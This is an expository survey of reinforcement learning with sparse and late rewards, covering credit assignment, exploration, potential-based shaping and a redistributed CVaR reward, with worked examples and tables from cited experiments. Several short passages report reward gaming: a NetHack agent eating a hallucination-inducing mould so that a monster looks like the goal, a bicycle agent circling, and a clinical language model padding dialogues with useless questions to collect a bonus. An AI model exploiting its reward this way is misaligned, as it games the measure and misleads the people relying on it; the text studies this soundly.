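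A learner can predict every recorded total correctly and still get the individual rewards wrong, for example by overestimating the early rewards by 5 and underestimating the late ones by 5. A new policy might combine the early part of one episode with the late part of another, but the Markov property prevents these errors from making its estimate badly wrong if the two parts meet in a state that the recordings visit often. Given that state, what happens after it is independent of what happened before it, so the recordings already contain such combinations. If the early errors differed between episodes that passed through the state, some of the predicted totals would be wrong. The early error must therefore be almost the same in all of these episodes, and the late error must cancel it.

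This argument is much weaker when the state contains the whole history, because each state then belongs to a single sequence. Jia and colleagues point out that this is true of language models, where the state is all the text so far. Adding a budget to the state can have a similar effect. In the coin-tossing example with careful and careless actions, only one recorded episode in a billion has a total cost of 0, so the data almost never include the budget that an always-careful agent would have at the end. A CVaR agent can avoid this problem by reusing recorded moves under other budgets.

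### When the total hides too much

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to a learner that collects its own data. Its algorithm reaches an error of ε in a number of episodes that grows as H³/ε², multiplied by a measure of how well a single dataset could cover all the policies under consideration and by a term for the complexity of the functions the learner fits. This bound is within a factor of about H of a comparable guarantee for per-step rewards.

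The algorithm estimates rewards and values jointly, and is optimistic about both when the data are inconclusive. Chen and colleagues show that a natural shortcut, fitting the rewards first and then being optimistic only about the values, can fail permanently. A wrong reward estimate can keep the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct that estimate.

They also prove that the gap can be exponential, using problems with only two steps and known transition probabilities, in which the rewards depend on d unknown numbers. When the learner sees the reward at each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough. When it sees only the total reward, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d, even to get within 0.1 of the best policy.

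Seeing only the total reward can make a simple problem much harder. Suppose the agent picks a direction in a space with 100 dimensions, and x is the cosine of the angle between this direction and a hidden target, minus ½. The first reward is x. The second is −x if x is negative and zero otherwise, so the total is max(0, x). An agent that sees the first reward can find the target by trying 100 suitable directions and solving 100 linear equations. An agent that sees only the total gets zero unless its direction is within 60 degrees of the target, which is true of about one direction in 20 million. The delay is only one step, so the difficulty comes entirely from the missing information. This does not contradict the polynomial result, because no single dataset could cover so many directions well.

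The CVaR penalty min(0, return − η) is flat in the same way. An agent that observed only this penalty could not distinguish an episode whose return barely exceeded η from a very good one. But a CVaR agent normally observes each reward as it arrives, so the exponential lower bound does not apply to it. The polynomial bounds do not apply directly either, because they concern the expected total or the expected number of good labels. Still, they make it unlikely that late reward alone is a fundamental obstacle, since learners with less information can often learn with polynomially more episodes. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between the two kinds of feedback probably comes from the algorithms. For example, a policy-gradient agent that updates only on min(0, final budget) uses every reward to calculate its budget but ignores the timing of those rewards when evaluating its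 actions.

Adding per-step rewards can change which policy is best unless the rewards have the right form. Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any fixed policy μ as per-step rewards leaves the best policy unchanged. For any other policy, the expected sum of these advantages over an episode equals that policy's expected return minus a constant, the expected return of μ. Using the action values Q instead can change the best policy, because each Q-value includes future rewards that later Q-values count again.

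### Experiments with language models

Training language models raises the same problem on a large scale. Zhang (2025) explains in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* that the usual method of training on human preferences scores only the finished text, which makes it hard to tell which tokens (words or parts of words) contributed to the score. Two experiments from 2026 compare outcome scores with more detailed feedback.

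*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) uses four methods to train a small two-layer transformer to output a sequence of symbols in reverse order. Two of them compare a group of sampled candidates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes candidates that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Kaddour's own method, TPO, calculates a target probability for each candidate from its score and current probability, then trains the model to match those targets. The other two, PPO and DG, learn from single samples.

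These are the results for reversing ten binary symbols, averaged over 10 or 20 random seeds:

| Reward | Measure | TPO | GRPO | DG | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each correct symbol | Steps to 1% wrong symbols | 55 | 352 | 202 | Not reached |
| For correct symbols before the first mistake | Steps to 1% wrong symbols | 159 | Not reached | 515 | Not reached |
| Only for a perfect sequence | Sequences with a mistake after training | 7.4% | 50.4% | Over 95% | Over 95% |

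Every method did worse as the feedback became less detailed, but the choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the reward. When Kaddour kept TPO's candidates and scores but replaced its update with an ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose from 7.4% to over 99%. This supports the view that the difficulty of learning from late rewards comes largely from the algorithm. PPO and DG still had error above 95% when given eight times as many prompts so that all methods used the same number of samples.

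However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of delay, because the reward is also very rare and gives no partial credit. A random sequence of ten binary symbols has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct, so an untrained model would average less than one success in a batch of 800 samples. A sequence with nine correct symbols earns nothing. Spreading a CVaR penalty over the steps changes only the delay.

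Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a medical language model with 4 billion parameters on simulated patients in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*. The model could ask about one finding at a time, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, before it committed to an action. One version of the training used GRPO and rewarded only the value of the final action minus the question penalties. The other added a bonus for each question, equal to λ times the reduction in uncertainty about the patient's condition. Murphy and Saenz tested both versions without the bonus.

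The experiments on the main task, diagnosing chest and abdominal complaints, used λ = 0.2, three training seeds and 60 test cases, with 12 sampled dialogues per case.

| | Before training | Outcome only | With bonus per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.251 | 0.285 ± 0.027 | 0.313 ± 0.024 |
| Moderate-risk cases with at least one near-optimal dialogue | 26% | 38% ± 18 | 67% ± 10 |
| Questions per case | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

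The optimal policy asks about 3.9 questions, so both versions learned to ask too few. The gain on the 35 moderate-risk cases is the clearest result. The average scores overlap between seeds. The test set contains only two high-risk cases, far too few to show whether the bonus made the model safer.

The bonus did not help consistently elsewhere. In a second task, choosing the dose of a blood thinner, Murphy and Saenz varied λ with one seed per setting:

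| λ | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

The optimal policy asks 2.77 questions here. A useful question reduces uncertainty by about 0.33, so at λ = 0.2 it earns a bonus of 0.066, more than twice the penalty for asking it. The model can then increase its reward by asking questions whose answers would not change its decision. At λ = 0.1 it asked close to the optimal number of questions but still scored lower than with no bonus. In a third task, reviewing requests for repeat prescriptions, the bonus also slightly lowered the average score, from 0.431 to 0.415, again with one seed.

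This happens because the bonus changes the objective. The reductions in uncertainty add up to the initial uncertainty minus the final uncertainty, so the model gets more reward for ending the dialogue better informed, whether or not the information is worth gathering. Redistributing a CVaR penalty also uses a telescoping sum, but that sum equals the final penalty it replaces.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the timing of rewards. Murphy and Saenz added the bonuses to the score of the complete dialogue, and GRPO then used this single number to update everything the model had written. The bonuses changed which dialogues scored well but did not direct credit to the individual questions that had earned them. Spreading a fixed penalty over the steps would make no difference to a learner that adds up its rewards this way before each update.

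## Exploration when rewards are sparse

To learn from a late reward, an agent has to compare episodes with different outcomes. If a thousand episodes all returned zero, it can learn nothing from them, even with a perfect method of credit assignment. It first has to produce an episode with a different outcome, which is the problem of exploration.

Pignatelli and colleagues use the key-to-door task to separate exploration from credit assignment. The agent must explore until it first picks up the key and opens the door in one episode, usually by luck. It then needs credit assignment to learn that the key mattered, so that it can succeed again on purpose. In experiments it is often hard to tell which has failed, because many common algorithms learn little from a few isolated successes. Replaying those successes more often can help a great deal, which suggests that the agent had already explored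 enough to learn the task. Nobody knows how high a success rate a given method needs before it starts to improve.

The number of zero rewards is a poor measure of how hard it is to find the best policy. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer could add a constant to every reward so that none is zero. In episodes of fixed length, the best policy would be the same and just as hard to find. Adding the constant does not change the information-based measure of sparsity described earlier, which their paper introduced.

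### The combination lock

Suppose an agent makes 20 choices in a row, each between two buttons. One sequence opens a lock and gives a reward of 1, and every other sequence gives 0. An agent that presses buttons at random has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of opening the lock in each episode, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to open it once. With 30 choices, it would need about a billion. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar lock to show that simple random exploration can be disastrous when an episode has many decisions, although it is only inefficient when an episode has one.

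Random exploration usually takes the form of ε-greedy, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value but picks at random with a small probability ε. Before the first success, this can be far worse than pressing buttons at random. All the estimates are still zero, so if the agent breaks ties by choosing the first button and ε is 0.1, it presses the second button only 5% of the time. For a code that uses each button ten times, the agent's chance of success is 0.95¹⁰ × 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 17 trillion per episode.

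Adding more noise would not solve the problem, because the agent draws its random actions independently at each step. If it gets the first 12 choices right by chance, it is no more likely to get them right again in the next episode and continue from there. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this kind of noise "dithering" and gives an example where the expected learning time doubles with each extra step. The alternative is deep exploration, in which the agent chooses actions for what they will allow it to learn several steps later. Osband, Blundell and colleagues had already combined this idea with neural networks in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016).

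Deep exploration requires the agent to observe something besides the reward. Suppose the reward is as sparse as before, but the agent can see its position, and each correct choice moves it to the next position while each wrong one sends it to a dead end. The agent can then repeat the choices that worked, return to the furthest position it has reached, and try an untested button there. It fails at most once per position, so it opens the lock within 21 episodes, or 11 on average.

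Without such clues, no strategy helps much. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proves that for every algorithm there is a deterministic task in which it must try about half of all action sequences to have an even chance of finding the best one. With 20 binary choices, that is about 524,000 episodes.

Some researchers make the lock harder by adding rewards that lead the wrong way. The version in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a reward of 0.1 half the time when the agent makes its first mistake, so an agent that follows the rewards it has found learns to make that mistake. In *ReversedQ* (2026), the first choice leads to one of two locks, with rewards of 0.25 and 1, and an agent that opens the lock with the smaller reward may never look for the other. Deliberate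 exploration can therefore look worse at first. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), the agent collected less reward than three standard agents while exploring a lock, but later reached the best possible reward in most runs.

### Rewarding novelty

A common remedy is to pay the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives the general form:

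reward used for learning = task reward + β × novelty bonus

where β sets the weight of the bonus. In a small environment, the bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state. An action then earns a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth time. Because the bonus is a reward, it spreads back through the value estimates, and the agent learns to make the journey to a distant state where it has tried little. Random noise has no such effect.

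Counting fails when the agent sees images, since it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Many methods use prediction error instead. Random network distillation (RND), for example, trains one network to predict the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The prediction error is higher on new images than on familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

These bonuses can keep rewarding the agent for watching an unpredictable source of images, such as a television showing static, because it can look new forever. They also shrink as the agent learns, so the reward it is trying to maximize keeps changing. Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, add that training on the sum of task rewards and bonuses makes credit assignment unstable. A late task reward may be mixed in with many unrelated bonuses.

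*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) scores a policy by the best of M attempts instead of adding an exploration bonus. Suppose exactly one of two buttons pays 1, and the agent assigns a 75% probability to the second. With one attempt, it should always press the second button, for an expected reward of 0.75. With two attempts, pressing the same button twice gains nothing, so the best policy presses the second button 75% of the time on each attempt. The expected reward of the better attempt is then 0.81.

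On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, this method did better than PPO with a bonus for random behaviour. It would probably help little with the lock, however, because it treats variation in its value estimates as uncertainty, and until the first success there is no reward to raise the estimate for one button above another.

### Returning to promising states

An agent with a simulator can save a promising state and restart from it, so it doesn't have to repeat 12 correct choices to test the thirteenth. Go-Explore keeps an archive of such states, returns to one of them and explores from there. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as designed for sparse or deceptive rewards.

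*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) presents GowU, a method that searches for high-scoring routes without training a policy. It runs many copies of a game in parallel, each taking mostly random actions for 3 to 20 steps. Copies that lose a life restart from the surviving copy with the highest score, with ties broken by the prediction error of random network distillation (RND). If every copy dies, they all return to earlier saved states. Once the search has found a high-scoring route, a second phase trains a policy by starting it near the end of the route and gradually moving the start back.

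Mhammedi and Cohan tested GowU on three Atari games known for difficult exploration. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, as *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the agent gets 100 points for a key, 300 for opening a door and nothing for anything else. The first three methods in this table train an agent on novelty bonuses:

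| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | about 14,500 | about 16,200 | about 2,300 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU, trained policy | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

The scores for the other methods come from their own papers. GowU also used extra information during its search, treating the loss of a life as a dead end. In Pitfall!, it treated any negative reward as a dead end too and switched off the game's timer. The final policies learned from the ordinary game rewards.

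The method also worked on simulated robots with a reward only for completing the task. Its policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials at opening a door, hammering a nail, moving a ball and steering a four-legged robot through a maze. For the three tasks with a robot hand, the search also used a reward for first touching the object.

Training the policies took far more simulated experience than the exploratory search. Finding rewards in these games is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was, provided the simulator can return to any saved state. A physical robot usually cannot do this. Ordinary learning methods still progress more slowly. For example, *SLOPE* (2026), which learns a shaped reward, reports only moderate improvements on Montezuma's Revenge over ten million steps.

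### Relabelled failures and demonstrations

Another approach, hindsight experience replay, helps the agent learn from failed episodes. The policy takes a goal as an input. When the agent misses its goal, the algorithm stores a second copy of the episode in which the goal is a state that the agent did reach. That copy counts as a success, so it provides a reward that can be credited to the actions that led to that state.

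In the lock, an agent that reached position 8 can relabel the episode with position 8 as the goal and learn how to get there. It can then return on purpose and try the next button. The agent still needs a way to choose its goals. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that picks sub-goals based on what the agent has learned so far. Relabelling works best when learning to reach one state helps the agent learn to reach others.

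A CVaR agent does something similar when it reuses a recorded episode with a different budget. In both cases the agent learns more from the episodes it has, but relabelling cannot add events that were never recorded.

Demonstrations supply starting states close to the reward. Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between two buttons. If someone has already opened it once, the agent can start with the first 19 choices made correctly, so a random press opens the lock half the time. Once the agent knows the last choice, it starts one position earlier, again with only one unknown choice. At two attempts per position, this reverse curriculum takes about 40 episodes.

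*FlashRFCL* (Choi, Tao and Christensen, 2026) trains simulated robots on 14 tasks that give a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. The robot begins near the end of a demonstration and moves to an earlier starting point after several successes in a row. It then practises from new starting positions, prioritising those where it occasionally succeeds. With one demonstration per task, the average success rate came close to 100% within an hour. Results changed little when the demonstrations included only the states and not the demonstrator's actions. One successful demonstration can be enough when the simulator can restart from any point along it, but the method relies on the demonstrator to find that first success.

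### When shaping reduces the number of episodes

Designers can also use shaping, which means adding rewards for progress. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a potential Φ, an estimate of how good the state is, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. The next section explains why this doesn't change the best policy.

Suppose the potential in the lock is 0.04 times the position, so it rises from 0.04 at the start to 0.8 at position 20. It is zero at the dead end and once the lock is open, and there is no discounting. At position 5, a correct choice gives a reward of 0.04 and a wrong one gives −0.2. An agent uses one-step Q-learning, starts with all estimates at zero, and always picks the action with the highest estimate. A wrong choice makes that button's estimate negative, so the agent tries the other button next time. A correct choice makes the estimate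 positive, so the agent repeats it. The agent opens the lock within 21 episodes without random exploration.

This shaping does not help an algorithm that uses only total rewards. An agent that fails at position 5 earns 4 × 0.04 − 0.2 = −0.04, and failing at any other position gives the same total. The algorithm therefore still cannot distinguish between failures, and it still needs about a million episodes.

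The designer could write this potential without knowing the code, because it only requires knowing that higher positions are closer to the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, get similar knowledge from a model that compares two images and predicts which is closer to the goal. The goal reward is 1, and they keep the potential below 0.9 so that the agent still gains by finishing the task.

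In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyse how much a rough estimate of each state's best achievable value can reduce the experience needed to learn. The true value is at most β times the estimate, where β is at least 1 (this β is unrelated to the weight of a bonus). Their algorithm shrinks exploration bonuses in states with low estimates and caps each state's learned value at β times its estimate.

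The cap allows the algorithm to give up on whole regions. Suppose β is 1.5, the best action in some state is worth 10, and another action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with an estimate of 4. That state is worth at most 6, so the algorithm soon stops going there. It also stops visiting any states that it can reach only through that action. If the estimate were 8, the state could be worth up to 12, and the algorithm would have to explore it. With K episodes of H steps and A actions, the main term in the bound on regret is

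H × β × V_max × √(S′AK)

ignoring logarithmic factors, where V_max is the largest estimate and S′ is the number of states that the algorithm cannot rule out. Without the estimates, the bound would depend on all the states.

Gupta and colleagues' simulations fit this account. Shaping helped most in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a corridor and could rule out one half. It helped less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Very inaccurate value estimates slowed learning considerably in the corridors, which have few routes to the goal. However, Gupta and colleagues produced their estimates by multiplying the true values by random factors, and designers seldom have estimates that good.

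### Partial credit and delay

Shaping gives the agent partial credit early, but partial credit can help exploration even when it arrives late. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct choice before its first mistake, with the total given only at the end of the episode. A total of 7 then means that the eighth choice was wrong. The agent can correct that choice in the next episode, so it opens the lock within 21 episodes.

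Laidlaw and colleagues generalise this with the effective horizon. They study a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and picks the action that leads to the highest average total. It then does the same for the next step. With A actions per step, the effective horizon is

k + log_A(m)

for the values of k and m that find the best policy most cheaply. The number of steps the algorithm needs grows exponentially with this number, so a small effective horizon means an easy task.

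For the original lock, the effective horizon is about as long as the episode, because even after a correct first choice, only one random completion in 524,288 succeeds. With partial credit, the average total reward is about 2 after a correct first choice and 0 after a wrong one, so a few random completions are enough to tell the two choices apart. This makes the effective horizon short, even if all the rewards arrive at the end of the episode.

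Delay makes no difference here partly because the algorithm adds up all later rewards before comparing actions. One-step TD would pass a late reward back slowly, but delay alone does not make the lock take exponentially long to explore.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed effective horizons for 155 deterministic tasks from standard benchmarks. The resulting bound had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. On 77 shaped versions of a set of grid tasks, the effective horizon predicted the effect of shaping on learning speed less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. An older measure based only on rewards within a fixed number of steps did worse for PPO, at 0.20, but better for DQN, at 0.70. So theory can explain when shaping should help but cannot yet reliably predict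 by how much.

### How a bad shaping function misleads

Shaping rewards are often based on the straight-line distance to the goal. Zhang points out that this distance is misleading in a maze, where the agent may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall. The proposed fix is to record which states the agent has moved between and base the distance on those connections.

Müller and Kudenko argue that with potential-based shaping, a poor potential only slows learning. That is true if the agent keeps exploring. If the potential in the lock has the wrong sign, so that it falls from −0.04 to −0.8, the agent gets a reward of 0.04 for a wrong choice at the first position and −0.04 for a correct one. The Q-learning agent described above soon settles on failing immediately and never switches to opening the lock, even though that is still the best policy.

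Some kinds of shaping can change which policy is best, and even a helpful shaping reward can lead an agent to exploit a flaw in the task's own reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Klissarov and colleagues used a learned reward for apparent progress to train an agent to reach a character called the Oracle in the game NetHack. The agent learned to eat a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster's appearance change at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the environment recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole and had often failed to reach the Oracle.

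### A safety task with a reward only at the end

Safety requirements often produce sparse rewards. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) simulates a vehicle that has 15 steps to reach a target without touching obstacles, while noise disturbs its movement. The vehicle must succeed with at least a given probability, such as 60%, and use as little power as possible on successful trips. A requirement that a whole trip be safe with at least a given probability is called a joint chance constraint.

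To enforce it, the vehicle gets a reward of λ at the last step if it has reached the target safely, and no reward otherwise. A larger λ makes success more important relative to power. The state includes the power used so far, much as a CVaR agent's state includes its budget. Giving the reward on arrival would shorten the delay, but the vehicle would still have to find the target first.

Schmid and colleagues trained the vehicle in three stages:

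1. They set λ high and started the vehicle at random points across the whole area. Some starts are close to the target, so early successes are likely, and the vehicle can build on them from further away.
2. They kept λ high and trained from the real starting point.
3. They adjusted λ after every episode, lowering it when the success rate was above the required level and raising it when it was below, until the two roughly matched.

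The result was compared with dynamic programming, which divides the area into small cells and calculates values backwards from the last step. It covers every cell, so it does not need to find the target by chance.

| Course | Power per successful trip, dynamic programming | Power per successful trip, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16.23 | 15.30 |
| Simple with a gap between obstacles | 14.31 | 16.30 |
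| Zigzag | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Scattered obstacles | 7.04 | 9.31 |

Reinforcement learning found workable routes on all four courses but used more power than dynamic programming on three of them. It took 91 to 132 minutes, while dynamic programming took less than two minutes for each value of λ. On the second course, the learned policy never used the gap as a shortcut. Schmid and colleagues suspect this is because the staged training begins with the safest possible policy and may never move far from it. They report no training run without the stages, so the experiment does not show how much the random starting points helped.

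## Spreading the tail-risk signal over the steps without changing the objective

The vehicle's reward depended on a single event, reaching the target safely. A CVaR penalty builds up from many separate rewards, so a designer can apply it as the losses happen. In the crater example, which had no discounting, this split a final penalty of 8 into 7 for the climb and 1 for the last move. With discounting, the budget changes scale after every move, so it is less obvious that the smaller penalties still add up to the right total.

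### The redistributed reward

The redistributed reward for one step is

min(0, z + r) − min(0, z)

where z is the budget before the step and r is the environment's reward. Since min(0, z) is the agent's current shortfall with a minus sign, this is the change in the shortfall that r causes. There are four cases:

| Budget z | z + r | Redistributed reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or more | Zero or more | 0 | z = 5, r = −1 gives 0 |
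| Zero or more | Below zero | z + r, the part of the loss that the cushion did not cover | z = 3, r = −10 gives −7 |
| Below zero | Below zero | r | z = −7, r = −1 gives −1 |
| Below zero | Zero or more | −z, the part of the gain that cancels the shortfall | z = −2, r = 5 gives 2 |

An agent with a large cushion above its threshold gets no reward for ordinary gains and losses, but when it is far below the threshold it gets the environment's own reward, as a risk-neutral agent would.

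The redistributed reward is never larger in magnitude than r, while the terminal-only reward has no such limit and reached −388 in the earlier example with discounting.

### Why the total stays the same

The budget after step t is zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ + rₜ)/γ, so zₜ + rₜ = γzₜ₊₁. Because γ is positive, it can move outside the minimum, and the redistributed reward becomes

γ min(0, zₜ₊₁) − min(0, zₜ)

The total over T steps, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, is

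[γ min(0, z₁) − min(0, z₀)] + [γ² min(0, z₂) − γ min(0, z₁)] + … + [γᵀ min(0, z_T) − γᵀ⁻¹ min(0, z_{T−1})]

All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

γᵀ min(0, z_T) − min(0, z₀)

The first term is the discounted terminal-only reward. The second depends only on the starting budget, which the policy cannot change. For a given starting budget, the two schemes differ by the same constant in every episode, so they rank all policies in the same order.

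The argument also holds for episodes that never end. The budget discounted back to the start, γᵀz_T, approaches z₀ plus the return as T grows. The total redistributed reward therefore approaches min(0, return + z₀) − min(0, z₀), even though the agent never receives the terminal-only reward.

Muni and colleagues illustrate this with the trajectory described earlier, where γ = 0.5:

| Step | Environment's reward | Budget before | Redistributed reward | Discount | Contribution to total |
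|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |

The redistributed rewards total −0.25. If the episode stops here, the final budget is −4, and the terminal-only reward is also worth 0.5⁴ × (−4) = −0.25 at the start. If the episode never ends, every further redistributed reward is zero, so the total remains −0.25.

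The agent receives a reward of +1 twice in this episode but gets credit only for the second, because that one reduces a shortfall and the first only adds to a surplus.

### Searching over starting budgets

The constant min(0, z₀) makes no difference when comparing policies for one starting budget, but it does matter in the outer search, which compares different budgets. Let v̄(s, z) be the best expected total of redistributed rewards from state s with budget z. It equals v(s, z) − min(0, z), where v is the terminal-only value. The search for the best CVaR has to add the missing term back:

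best CVaR = max over z of { −z + [v̄(s₀, z) + min(0, z)] / α }

The two routes from S to G show what happens without it. This table uses α = 0.2 and no discounting:

| Starting budget z | Best route | v̄ | Formula with min(0, z) | Formula without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Either | 0 | −13 | −13 |
| 5 | Long | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| 3 | Short | −1 | −8 | −8 |
| 0 | Short | −4 | −20 | −20 |
| −20 | Short | −4 | −100 | 0 |
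| −100 | Short | −4 | −420 | 80 |

With the correction, the search correctly picks a budget of 5 and the long route. Without it, the formula grows without limit as the budget falls, so the search picks the lowest budget available. An agent that starts that far below its threshold counts every reward in full, so it maximises the ordinary expected return and takes the short route. A programmer who forgets the correction therefore removes the risk aversion, and might not notice because the agent would still learn a sensible risk-neutral policy. One warning sign would be a CVaR estimate higher than any return the robot can get, like the 80 in the last row.

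The correction is zero for positive starting budgets. If rewards are never positive, the best threshold is never positive either, so a programmer could also avoid the problem by searching only budgets of zero or more.

### A case of potential-based shaping

The redistributed reward is an example of a much older method. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer was the potential-based shaping described earlier, which adds

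γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. According to *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of course notes, Porteus had published a similar result in 1975.

In the augmented problem, the state includes the budget, so the designer can choose Φ(s, z) = min(0, z). The terminal-only scheme gives zero reward at each step, so the shaped reward is just the added part:

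γ min(0, z′) − min(0, z) = min(0, γz′) − min(0, z) = min(0, z + r) − min(0, z)

This is the redistributed reward. Muni and colleagues derive it differently, by adding and subtracting min(0, z) in the CVaR objective, and do not present it as shaping.

*Reward Shaping* proves the general result by working backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the shaping has lowered the value of every possible next state s′ by Φ(s′). Then the value of taking action a in state s is

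E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = E[r + γV(s′)] − Φ(s) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

The shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. The value of s also falls by Φ(s), so the same reasoning applies to the previous step. Because Q and V fall by the same amount, advantages don't change. Measured by advantage, each action therefore deserves the same credit under the terminal-only and redistributed schemes, though an agent may find that credit easier to estimate under one than the other.

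The backward argument starts at the final step and has to hold there, so the designer must also subtract Φ from the final reward. For CVaR, this reduces the final reward to min(0, z_T) − min(0, z_T) = 0. A designer who added the redistributed rewards but kept the original final reward would count each shortfall twice. After the correction for the starting budget, the outer search would divide 2v by α, which is the same as dividing v by α/2. An agent meant to maximise CVaR at α = 0.1 would therefore maximise it at 0.05.

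Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) describe an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

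A designer could make a similar mistake with CVaR by penalizing each new shortfall without rewarding recoveries. Muni and colleagues' trajectory would then score −0.5 instead of −0.25, and a policy that often dipped below its threshold and recovered would look worse than it is.

Many other potentials would also preserve the objective. Klassen notes that the ideal one is the optimal value function, because the agent then only has to learn which actions keep the shaped value at zero. By comparison, min(0, z) is crude, because it is the value the agent would have if all its future rewards were zero. When the robot slides into the crater with a budget of 3, a final shortfall of 8 is already certain, but min(0, z) is still zero, and the penalty begins only on the next move, when the robot starts to climb.

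Adding the potential to the initial Q-values is a simpler way to get the effect of shaping. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that does this and keeps its original rewards makes the same updates as an agent with shaped rewards. For CVaR, that means keeping the terminal-only reward and starting each Q-value at min(0, z) instead of zero.

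### Earlier versions of the same reward

The idea of rewarding an agent for reducing a deficit appeared in a theory of animal behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2011), in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*, describe an animal's internal state by quantities such as its levels of food and water. Its "drive" d is the distance between this state and an ideal one. The reward for an outcome is the reduction in drive:

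reward = d(before) − d(after)

Food is therefore worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, much as a reward of +1 is worth more to a CVaR agent below its threshold. Keramati and Gutkin also suggest adding the internal state to the external one, so the animal can learn different actions for different levels of need.

Their formula differs from potential-based shaping when there is discounting, because it has no γ inside the difference. Suppose an animal with a single need is 10 units short of food and γ is 0.9. If it eats 4 units and then 6, its discounted reward is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4. If it eats 6 and then 4, the reward is 9.6, even though both sequences end at the ideal state. In general, maximising this reward minimises the discounted sum of all future drives. That makes sense for an animal, which suffers for as long as it is hungry. A CVaR agent's objective should depend only on its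 final shortfall, so its reward needs the γ inside the difference.

Ávila Pires and colleagues put the construction in a general form in their Theorem 20. They consider an agent that maximises the expected value of f(z₀ + return) for some function f, with the budget in its state. A designer can turn this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with discount factor κ by using a reward proportional to

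κf(z′) − f(z) + (1 − κ)f(0)

provided that

f(γz) = κf(z) + (1 − κ)f(0) for every z

The equation ensures that rescaling the budget does not change the agent's preferences. If the task has a fixed maximum length, the theorem also requires the expected size of the new reward to be bounded. For discounted tasks that may never end, f must be Lipschitz, meaning its slope is bounded. If γ is below 1, κ must also be below 1.

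For CVaR, f(z) is min(0, z), which satisfies the equation with κ = γ and has a slope of at most 1. The formula then gives the redistributed reward. With f(z) = z, it gives the environment's own reward r. With f(z) = −|z|, it gives a reward for agents that should reach an exact total, such as three apples. Ávila Pires and colleagues point out that this construction is the same as Keramati and Gutkin's.

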